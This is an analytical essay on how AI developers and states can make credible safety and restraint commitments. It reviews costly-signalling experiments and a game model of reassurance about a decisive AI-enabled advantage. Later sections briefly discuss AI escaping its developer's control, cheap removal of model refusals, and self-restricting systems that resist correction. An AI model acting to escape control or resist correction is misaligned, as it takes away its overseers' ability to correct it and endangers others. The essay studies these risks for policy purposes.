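A conditional promise can serve a receiver better than an unconditional one that the sender will break. Suppose a regulator relaxes its own precautions because a developer has promised unconditionally to pause, and the developer drops the promise when a careless rival catches up. The regulator is then less prepared just as the risk from both companies rises. If the developer had stated the condition, the regulator could have watched the rival and prepared for the promise to lapse. The rival would also have known what it could do to keep the promise in force.

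This argument is strongest for safeguards with a large competitive cost. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises that cost relatively little, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve deploying models above a certain capability level. If a company made even these promises conditional on its rivals, it would be hard to believe that competition was the reason.

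When a developer promises a safeguard on the condition that rivals adopt it too, receivers can also look at whether it is trying to bring that condition about. A developer that wants the safeguard but cannot adopt it alone has good reason to publish evidence of what it has done, pay for outside checks, and support laws that bind its competitors, while one that hopes it will never have to deliver has reason to resist all three. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic's efforts on regulation seemed to lag behind what its own reasoning implied. Amodei's call in November for a law that would slow every leading developer is closer to what that reasoning requires.

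## Whether observers believe costly signals

Costly signals are less worth sending if receivers often misread them. If the receiver in the delay example had a 50% chance of drawing the right conclusion, trust worth 10 would bring the careful developer 5 on average, less than the 6 it lost by delaying. Researchers have used surveys and laboratory games to study how people react to costly signals, and have looked for the signals' effects in past international crises. Most of this work concerns threats of war, but a few studies cover promises of restraint, which are more like AI commitments.

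### Quek's test of the four forms

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X and Country Z disputed a piece of territory, and that X had sent a signal threatening war unless Z withdrew. Quek left the countries unnamed so that participants could not draw on their opinions of real ones.

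Each person read about one of the four forms of cost, chosen at random, with the cost set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". About 140 people read each of the twelve descriptions. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Form of cost | Average belief at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
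|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Threats with a high cost were more believable than costless threats for every form of signal except installment costs, where the increase was small enough to be chance. A low cost made threats more believable only when it was reducible. For the other three forms, threats with a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than threats with a cost of 0, but each difference could also be chance.

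Quek suggests that a sender who pays 2 when it could have paid 10 may look half-hearted, as in Fearon's "all or nothing" reasoning. Reducible costs may avoid this problem because the sender has an obvious reason to follow through, which is to get its money back. Quek offers this only as a conjecture, and it does not explain why a small tied-hands cost did not help. A sender with tied hands also has an obvious reason to follow through, since it would otherwise have to pay.

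### How much the wording mattered

At a cost of 0, all four forms are the same costless threat, so the four groups should have given similar scores. Their averages instead ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for any form except reducible costs. Quek's significance tests imply a margin of error of roughly half a point for such comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. He assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording probably caused it.

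Quek's published instructions suggest how this could have happened. The tied-hands group read that X "will pay a cost of 0 if X fulfills its threat", which some may have taken to mean that war would cost X nothing. The reducible-cost group read that X would get back 0 if it fulfilled its threat and 0 if it did not, which draws attention to how little X had to gain by following through.

A small reducible cost raised belief by 0.93, but from the lowest starting point of the four signals, which weakens the finding that only reducible costs work when they are small. Its score of 4.04 was still below the 4.18 for a small tied-hands cost and the 4.45 for a costless threat in the tied-hands wording.

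If the wording moved every score in a group by the same amount, the comparisons within each group are still sound, and reducible costs had the largest effect. But the wording may have mattered mostly at a cost of 0, where sentences about getting back nothing are odd. In that case it would be better to compare every score with the average of the four costless groups, about 3.75. A small reducible cost then adds 0.3 and a small tied-hands cost adds 0.4, so neither form has a clear advantage. A new experiment could settle the question by giving all four groups the same description of a costless threat.

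The scores at a cost of 10 fit the theory better. Reducible and tied-hands costs, the two forms that make it more expensive for the sender to break its word, both averaged about 4.9, while sunk and installment costs averaged about 4.3. Even here, some of the tied-hands score may come from the wording.

These results are therefore not evidence that a token deposit by an AI developer would convince anyone. Quek also tested only deposits that the sender could recover in full, whereas a developer that spends money on interpretability tools might recover a third of it.

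### When belief and honesty come apart

Quek asked what people believed but did not test whether they were right to believe it. Several experiments with real senders and receivers indicate that people can ignore informative signals and trust uninformative ones.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly gave some senders more resolve than others and let them pay a sunk cost to back a threat. The resolved senders were more likely to pay, so the payment was evidence of resolve. But receivers were no more likely to yield when they saw it. The cost was 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, which in theory was enough to separate resolved senders from bluffers. Receivers may have judged the payment by how large it looked rather than by who would be willing to make it. If AI audiences do the same, a small company could get little credit for a sacrifice that no careless rival would match,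 while a rich company could impress people with a sum that is trivial to it.

Costless threats can also work. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had participants play a game in which a defender faced a series of challengers. Only some defenders gained more by fighting than by giving way, and challengers could not tell which ones. In one version, the defender could send each challenger a free, private message, so the defender had no reputation to protect. Theory predicts that every defender will threaten to fight and that challengers will ignore the threat. Defenders almost always made the threat, but it deterred challengers in the early rounds, and defenders who had made it became more willing to fight.

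This may help explain why 54 percent of the people in the later survey who read about a sunk cost of 0 still found the threat credible. It also means that an AI company may win some trust with an announcement that costs it nothing. Economists would see through such an announcement, but regulators should not assume that the public has.

Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, studied promises instead of threats. Some promises took the sender more effort to make than others. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not expect the laborious promises to be more reliable. They may have been rewarding the effort itself. A company that publishes a long and careful safety framework could similarly earn goodwill from readers who have no firm view on whether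 the company will follow it.

Political leaders respond to costly signals, at least in surveys. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved they thought a country was. The Israeli public responded too. But the leaders differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and these differences correlated with their general outlook on foreign policy but not with their military or political experience. The same AI commitment could therefore persuade one official in a rival government but not a colleague with the same briefing.

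### The dispute over audience costs

A public vow can convince an opponent only if the opponent expects the leader's audience to punish a retreat. Some scholars who have looked for this effect in real crises doubt that it matters much. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and, in a passage that Quek quotes, found little evidence that such audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of the mechanism in crises since 1945. They argue that leaders think it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, and that voters care more about whether a policy is sound than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

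Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba is one of the examples that inspired the theory. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) points out that historical evidence suggests Khrushchev did not pay serious attention to American domestic politics. If so, the anger Kennedy would have faced for backing down was real but did not work as a signal.

Defenders of the theory reply that historians study crises, whereas audience costs matter most in disputes that are settled before they become crises. Suppose the threatening leader faces high audience costs in 50 of 100 disputes. Opponents take these leaders seriously and settle 40 of those disputes early, but settle only 10 of the other 50. Historians who study the 50 disputes that became crises will find high audience costs in only 10 of them, and may conclude that audience costs rarely matter. The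 argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters would expect to find little evidence of audience costs in crises.

Takei and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighboring state. In one version, the other country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the second, the leader made no threat and did nothing. Respondents thought the leader's own people would be 28.6 percentage points less approving after the empty threat. The threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points for a democratic leader and 24 for a dictator.

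The experiment shows that people can recognize a foreign leader's audience costs when asked about them. It does not show that a government would think of them unprompted, or that they were the reason people took the threat seriously. Respondents also expected a dictator to lose about as much approval as an elected leader, but a dictator can often survive disapproval. A company can too, as Anthropic did after it withdrew its promise to pause.

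### Alliances, nuclear weapons and shows of force

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares two ways for a nuclear power to protect a friendly country. The nuclear power can sign a formal alliance, which mainly ties its hands, or station nuclear weapons on the friend's territory, which takes money and effort. Using data on foreign deployments from 1950 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sechser found that alliances with nuclear powers helped deter attacks, but that stationing weapons added little. In their summary for LSE (2014), they note that many countries that hosted nuclear weapons were never attacked, but neither were many that did not, and the difference was statistically negligible.

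These results favor tied hands, but the signals they compare combine more than one kind of cost. As Quek's example of the nuclear base shows, a deployment includes both sunk and installment costs, so the weak result counts against both. The nuclear power may also have sent its weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the deployments look less effective than they were. And governments tend to form alliances with countries they would want to defend anyway, so some of a treaty's apparent effect may come from an interest that existed before it.

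Deploying soldiers raises a similar question. A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers are supposed to oblige the country that sent them to fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that such forces do not deter attacks, whereas larger ones do. North Korea did not attack the South in 1949, when substantial American forces were there, but did in 1950, when only a small force remained. Other things also changed between those years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the troops. The article also argues that a large enough British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany, but nobody can test this claim.

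Research on shows of force has reached different conclusions about why they work. *Strength in Signals* (Post 2014), a master's thesis, compared demonstrations by land, sea and air forces. It found that spending more on a demonstration did not change the outcome of a crisis, but that opponents were more likely to comply when the demonstration included an element that tied the sender's hands. Ten years later, *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* (Post and Sechser) analyzed new data on threats. It confirmed that mobilizing troops makes a threat more effective, but concluded that mobilization probably works by changing the local balance of military power rather than through its political effects.

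If they are right, some of the historical success of costly signals is weak evidence about AI promises. Tanks near a border help win a battle whatever the opponent believes about the government that sent them. Publishing a safety framework has no comparable physical effect. The nearest equivalent would be a measure that makes a promise harder to break, such as holding AI chips abroad.

### Experiments on promises of restraint

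Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked what makes people believe a powerful country that promises to stop after getting what it wants. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a scenario set in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China's leader promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused.

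The researchers randomized whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. They also randomized whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more concessions afterwards. Respondents then judged whether China would still challenge American forces in the region if the United States gave in.

A record of keeping the agreement made China's promise more believable, by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Military superiority made the promise less believable, by about 0.2 points, but made China's threat more believable. The good record did not make the threat less believable, so a country can apparently build a reputation for restraint without looking weak. Respondents were also about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand when it had kept its word to Vietnam. However, the good record helped China about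 as much when it was the stronger side as when it was the weaker one, so it did not reduce the loss of believability caused by military superiority.

Case studies also suggest that a credible threat can fail when its target doesn't believe that complying will spare it. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* examines efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and argues that governments often defy a strong state because they expect it to punish them even if they comply. Libya was initially a success for coercion, but what happened later could make other governments doubt such promises. As Cebul and colleagues recount, Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government.

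Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out a weakness in the experiment on the islands. When China broke its agreement with Vietnam, it also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken promise. Takei's experiment separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Half of them also read that the buildup could be considered a departure from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

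Those who learned of the earlier commitment were less willing to believe the country's future ones, and they seem to have held it against a rival more than an ally. For China, belief fell by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would likely believe it fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the share of likely believers fell by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

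Takei's study supports only part of the claim that Patell and Guest cite it for, that audience costs can make assurances credible. Takei measured how much foreigners' trust fell after a country broke a promise. He did not test whether the prospect of losing that trust would make a new promise more believable, which he calls an open question. He also measured a cost imposed by foreigners, whereas audience costs usually come from a leader's own public.

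The evidence on whether voters punish leaders who break promises is mixed. Takei describes two experiments, by Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Quek in 2017, in which Americans disapproved of a leader who broke a commitment to stay out of a conflict. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, they did not find the effect. A government that promises restraint in military AI should therefore not assume that voters will enforce the promise.

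### What carries over to AI audiences

None of these experiments was about AI, and the people who judge AI commitments differ from the respondents in important ways. Quek told people exactly what each signal had cost. Outsiders rarely know what a training pause cost a developer, so they may disbelieve an honest signal before they consider what it means. A regulator that can demand documents is closest to the position of Quek's respondents. It may also judge signals better than they did, because it deals with many companies and can learn what cost a careless one would have accepted.

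Directors and investors have more expertise than the general public and more money at stake. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that experienced decision-makers are more patient than ordinary citizens and better at thinking several moves ahead. They expect such people to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly. That may be true of a company's board too, but directors and investors don't want the same things as a foreign government. An investor who believes a promise to pause will expect lower revenue and may press the company to drop the promise for that reason.

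Rival governments are probably the hardest audience to convince. If Takei's result applies to them, they are likely to hold a broken promise against the sender more than an ally would, and the Knesset study suggests that their leaders will read the same signal in different ways. They also have much more to lose from a mistake than someone answering a survey. Suppose a government would gain 5 by slowing its own AI program if its rival's promise is honest, and lose 20 if it is not. It should slow down only if it is more than 80 percent sure of the promise. The most convincing signal in Quek's experiments scored 4.95 on average, where 5 meant that people thought the sender "somewhat likely" to follow through.

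The finding most likely to apply to AI policy is that a sender's record affects whether observers trust it. Takei's respondents lost trust in China even though its earlier commitment was vague and the buildup only arguably broke it. AI companies accused of breaking their promises often reply that the wording did not cover the case, as xAI did over its honesty test. Even if that reply is legally sound, the company may lose some credibility. But the respondents knew about the earlier commitment because Takei told them. In the AI industry, watchdogs and journalists have to inform observers about past commitments.

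A loss of credibility may also have limited consequences. Takei found that people who had learned of the broken commitment were not significantly less willing for the United States to work with the Chinese or Japanese government. Customers may likewise keep buying from an AI company after they stop believing its promises.

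## How the four forms perform if AI shifts the balance of power

A penalty deters a sender only if someone will be able to impose it. Powerful AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on other states at little risk. Allies and trading partners might then be unable to punish it. Rivals who expect this have a reason to attack the state before it gains that lead, even if it has no wish to harm them.

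In February 2026, Patell and Guest asked whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a lead in power gained through AI to threaten their survival. They adapted Fearon's crisis games to signals of restraint and solved a version for each of the four forms of cost.

### The game

State A is about to gain the advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and state B cannot tell which.

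1. A sends a signal of size *m*, which may be zero.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack starts a war that costs each side 10 and ends the game.
3. If B waits, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

Exploitation is worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B loses 200 from it. If A holds back, neither side gains or loses anything apart from the signal. Patell and Guest use letters for these amounts, so the numbers here are illustrations.

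Without a signal, B weighs a certain loss of 10 against the chance of losing 200. It waits only if it is at least 95 percent sure that A is restrained. Both types of A want B to wait.

An aggressive A's payoffs depend on the form of the signal.

| Form of cost | B attacks | B waits and A exploits | B waits and A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −10 − *m* | 50 − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −10 | 50 − *m* | −*m* |
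| Tied hands | −10 | 50 − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible | −10 − *m* | 50 − *m* | 0 |

A restrained A has the same payoffs, except that exploitation brings it −*m* instead of 50 − *m*.

### Why sunk and installment costs fail

Sunk costs fail here, as they can with a developer's promise, because a sender that plans to cheat gains more from being trusted. An aggressive A that pays *m* avoids the attack, exploits its lead and gets 50 − *m*. If it doesn't pay, B attacks and A loses 10, so the cost must exceed 60 to deter it. A restrained A also avoids a war by paying, but it gains nothing afterwards, so it will pay at most 10. An aggressive A would therefore accept any cost that a restrained A would accept.

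A more destructive war would not change this. If war cost A 100, a restrained A would pay up to 100 and an aggressive one up to 150. The gap is always the 50 that only an aggressive A gains from exploitation.

Installment costs fail for the same reason. A war cancels the payments not yet due, but if B waits, A owes them whether or not it exploits its lead. An aggressive A will again accept up to 60 and a restrained one up to 10. Patell and Guest see one indirect benefit in wasteful spending, since voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government has also spent their money on it.

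### Why tied hands and deposits can work

With a tied-hands cost, A incurs the penalty *m* only if it exploits its lead. Once the penalty reaches 50, an aggressive A does at least as well by holding back. B can work this out and wait, whatever it believes about A's intentions. Both types of A accept the penalty because B would attack if they refused. In this game, a penalty of 40 would leave B in the same danger as before, because an aggressive A would still gain 10 by exploiting its lead.

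A deposit of 50 has the same effect if A recovers it only by holding back. But it is riskier for A than a tied-hands penalty, because if B attacked by mistake after A had paid, A would lose the deposit as well as the 10 that the war costs, or 60 in total. A restrained A that expects an attack unless it pays should therefore make the deposit only if it thinks the chance of such a mistake is below about 17 percent.

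### Binding conduct and revealing intentions

A penalty or deposit of 50 keeps B safe, but B does not learn A's type from it. In the same way, a large enough penalty made a developer's promise reliable without showing whether the developer was careful.

That safety lasts only as long as the penalty does, so B has to keep checking that the penalty is still in place and large enough to deter A. If B had instead learned that A had no wish to exploit its lead, B could stay calm when a treaty lapsed or a deposit lost its value.

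Patell and Guest found a special case in which the two types do separate. An aggressive A may fear that if it holds back, B will catch up and threaten it. Suppose it therefore counts holding back as a loss of 15, and the penalty for exploiting its lead is 65. If it accepts the penalty, it loses 15 whether it exploits its lead or holds back. It would lose only 10 in a war now, so it refuses the penalty and B attacks. A restrained A does not have this fear, so it accepts the penalty and keeps the peace.

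For the types to separate in this way, an aggressive A must lose at least as much by holding back as it would from war, and the penalty must be at least 60, which is the gain from exploitation plus the loss from war. A deposit can separate the types under the same conditions, but sunk and installment costs still cannot, even with the fear of being overtaken. Yoder reports a similar pattern in other models of reassurance, where the greediest states reveal their aims and accept the opposition that follows.

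B learns A's type in this case, but it has to fight a war whenever A is aggressive. B would be better off with a penalty that both types accepted and obeyed.

### Growing power

A penalty deters A only if it is large enough when A decides whether to exploit its lead, which may be years after A made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose trade sanctions would cost A 60 today. If AI later makes A's economy so productive that it hardly needs to trade, the same sanctions might cost it only 12. An aggressive A could agree to the penalty, wait for its advantage, and then break its promise at a profit of 38. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to wait.

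The usual ways of punishing a state work only if it will later need something from others, such as trade, allies or votes in international bodies. A dominant state might need none of these. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of outgrowing its rivals peacefully and keeping their respect, but they doubt this loss would be enough to make its promise credible.

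### Changing leaders

A restrained government may also turn aggressive before it has to choose. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today, but sees a chance *p* that A will be aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. B then loses 200*p* on average if it waits, and 10 if it goes to war. It waits only if *p* is at most 10/200, or 5 percent. In general, B waits only if *p* is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from exploitation.

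Even a stable government might exceed that limit. If the chance of a change is 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 5 percent in the third year. B will also rarely be certain about A's present government. If B already sees a 3 percent chance that A is aggressive, it can tolerate only about a 2 percent chance that a restrained A will change.

Patell and Guest derive this limit by assuming that a newly aggressive A would exploit its lead. That assumption suits a signal that only reveals intentions, but they apply it to tied hands, where it is too pessimistic. A penalty of 50 would also deter a leader who became aggressive later, if exploitation was worth no more than 50 to that leader. After a change of leaders, a binding penalty stops working only if the new leaders value exploitation more, mind the penalty less, or can cancel it.

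New leaders may well care less about the audience costs of breaking their predecessors' promises. Yoder quotes Fearon's observation that promises about the distant future are not tied as directly to the leader who made them as promises made in a crisis. Fearon concluded that sunk costs might be the only feasible signals over such long periods. Sunk costs don't work in Patell and Guest's game either, which leaves deposits and penalties that outlast a government.

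The advantage could change who governs A. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could empower dictators at home. B therefore has to estimate the intentions of A's possible future governments as well as its current one.

### Adding up modest measures

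Patell and Guest doubt that any measure the United States could adopt soon would be enough on its own, so they propose combining several. In the game solved above, penalties that add up to 40 are no better than none. But in practice, B would not know exactly how much an aggressive A wanted to exploit its lead.

Suppose B sees an 8 percent chance that A is aggressive, and thinks exploitation could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to an aggressive A, with every value equally likely. Without a penalty, B faces an 8 percent risk and attacks. A combined penalty of 40 would have a 40 percent chance of deterring an aggressive A, which lowers the risk to 4.8 percent, and B waits.

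Many of the proposed layers would make it harder for one American leader to act alone. Presidents have ordered limited military action without asking Congress first, reporting it within 48 hours and ending it within 60 days. A strike with AI-designed weapons might be over before the 48-hour report is due. Patell and Guest suggest requiring consultation beforehand, but the wording would determine whether the requirement covered such a strike. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a short attack by machines. Covert operations need tighter rules too, because a president can restrict notice of them to eight congressional leaders.

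The United States could also end the defense secretary's power to restrict some details of AI-derived weapons programs to the leaders and a few senior staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write that respect into the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Regular diplomacy would give adversaries new evidence as leaders changed.

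B could read a new law but would find it much harder to tell whether officials obeyed it in secret programs. Some of these measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted rules for AI-derived superweapons, rivals might conclude that it was close to having them.

### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty does not depend on other states' strength or willingness to act. Patell and Guest imagine a mechanism that would lock or destroy some of state A's key assets if it detected that A had launched a first strike, an attack meant to prevent retaliation, for example by cutting power to A's military data centers.

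B would have to verify that the mechanism worked, that A could not disable it, and that A was not building replacement systems outside its reach. A would need to be sure that B could not trigger it with forged evidence. An override would protect A from false alarms, but it would also let an aggressive A escape the penalty.

The parties would also have to decide how long the penalty lasts. Locking the data centers for a week might do A little harm if its attack had already succeeded, while destroying them would make a false alarm disastrous.

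### Removing the option to exploit

If A could not exploit its lead at all, B would not have to worry about A's wishes, A's next leaders or the size of any penalty. Patell and Guest call a step that achieves this a foreclosure guarantee. A could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that reliably refuse to help with an attack. It could also build what Patell and Guest call active shields, which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. As a precedent, they cite the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Those locks stop an unauthorized person from firing the weapon, but they don't stop the government that holds the codes.

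To rely on such a guarantee, B would need to verify that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help A attack, and that A had no others. Both are difficult. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data center's capacity, but that telling which algorithms are running there is far harder. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also cheaply remove its refusals, so B would have to check repeatedly that A had not changed the model.

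The restrictions might also have to be very broad. An AI system that is good at research in general could help design weapons even if nobody trained it for that, and it could help build a successor without the restrictions. In theory, each generation could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restrictions. Patell and Guest warn that this would be extremely hard to achieve and might stop people from correcting a system that turned out to be dangerous.

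Active shields would help only if they made up a large part of A's arsenal. Their sensors would have to detect which side attacked first, and both sides would have a reason to deceive them. A simpler design could turn off a missile when it entered B's airspace, which would require only the missile's location. But A could not use that missile to retaliate against B's territory, so it would also give up some of its deterrent.

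### Signals that cost an aggressive state more

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Patell and Guest by December 2026, but other research bears on their assumptions.

The result for sunk costs assumes that the signal costs both types the same. A signal would separate the types if it cost 8 for a restrained A and 65 for an aggressive A. Admitting international inspectors to military laboratories might come close to this, because an aggressive A would have attack plans for them to find. But the difference in cost has to be at least 50, the full value of exploitation. Inspectors also cannot find plans that a later government has not yet made.

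Other measures would reduce what an aggressive A could gain. Suppose A gives B strong cyber defenses, which costs either type 5 and lowers the value of exploitation from 50 to 10. An aggressive A would still provide them, since it would end up with 5 instead of losing 10 in a war. B would therefore learn nothing about A's type. But a penalty of 10 would now be enough to make A hold back.

B can also protect itself without A's help. Mazarr recommends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States make its society and AI infrastructure harder to attack and preserve its ability to retaliate. If B did the same, A would gain less from exploiting B, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter A.

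### Responses short of war

B's choice between war and waiting is also artificially narrow. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) models a declining state that can adopt limited containment, and finds that this makes a rising state's cooperation more informative.

Suppose an aggressive A could either seize something worth 8 now and reveal its aggression, or behave well and gain 50 later. If good behavior wins B's full trust, A will wait. But if B obstructs A's progress however A behaves, leaving A only a 10 percent chance of the later gain, waiting is worth 5 and an aggressive A takes the 8. If A behaves well anyway, B has good reason to think A is restrained and can avoid a war. Even a restrained A has to put up with the obstruction, because if good behavior ended it, an aggressive A would behave well and wait too.

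Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the declining state can choose any response from inaction to limited harassment to full-scale war. In the model, limited responses both prevent war and let the rising state show its intentions by holding back. This challenges the idea that fearful states will often attack harmless rivals by mistake. The result may apply less well to AI if a lead could become decisive within weeks, because limited measures might not slow the rising state in time.

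### If B doubts that the advantage is coming

The game assumes that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage if B waits. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would obtain it, and whether it would want to exploit it. If B puts the chance that the advantage is possible at 50 percent, and the chance that A would obtain it also at 50 percent, B will wait as long as the chance that A is aggressive is no more than 20 percent. The limit is 5 percent when the advantage is certain. If B also expected to catch up within a few years, A's restraint would have to last only until then.

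B will be even more patient if war would be very costly or unlikely to work. If war cost B 100 instead of 10, it would accept a 50 percent risk of exploitation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Mazarr adds that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk anyway, especially if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

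Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment at which one country could come to dominate the rest. A would then have many chances to show restraint, and B would have many chances to respond if A did not. But A could also exploit its lead gradually. If B lost 5 at each of forty steps, it would lose 200 in total, although no single step would justify a war in which it lost 10.

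Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Much of the disagreement is about how certain the advantage is. In the game too, promises are worthless if B is sure that A will gain the advantage and that no penalty will survive the change in power. Modest measures can make a difference only if B has doubts.

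### If A loses control of its AI

In the game, the only threat to B is A's decision. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could also end with people losing control of AI. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained but sees a 6 percent chance that A's AI will escape its control and cost B 200. B's expected loss is 12, so it attacks. No deposit or penalty tied to A's intentions would change this calculation. A would have to show that its AI was safe, or agree not to build it yet.

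### If the players are companies

A company cannot start a war to stop a competitor, but it can speed up its own work, cut back its safety checks, or ask a government to step in. If it would lose 10 by taking these steps and 200 if a ruthless leader overtook it, it faces the same choice as B.

Penalties may remain more effective between companies than between states, because a court can still fine a company or order it to stop, however far ahead of its competitors it gets. This protection would weaken if the government came to depend on the company so heavily that it no longer dared to enforce the law.

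But a company's promise doesn't bind its government. Patell and Guest note that the United States can buy advanced AI from private developers, and that adversaries may assume close ties even where few exist. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a system that plays Go better than any human, as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use would have given such analysts more reason to think so. So however firmly a company had bound itself, a foreign government deciding whether to wait would still need to know whether Washington could take over the company's model.
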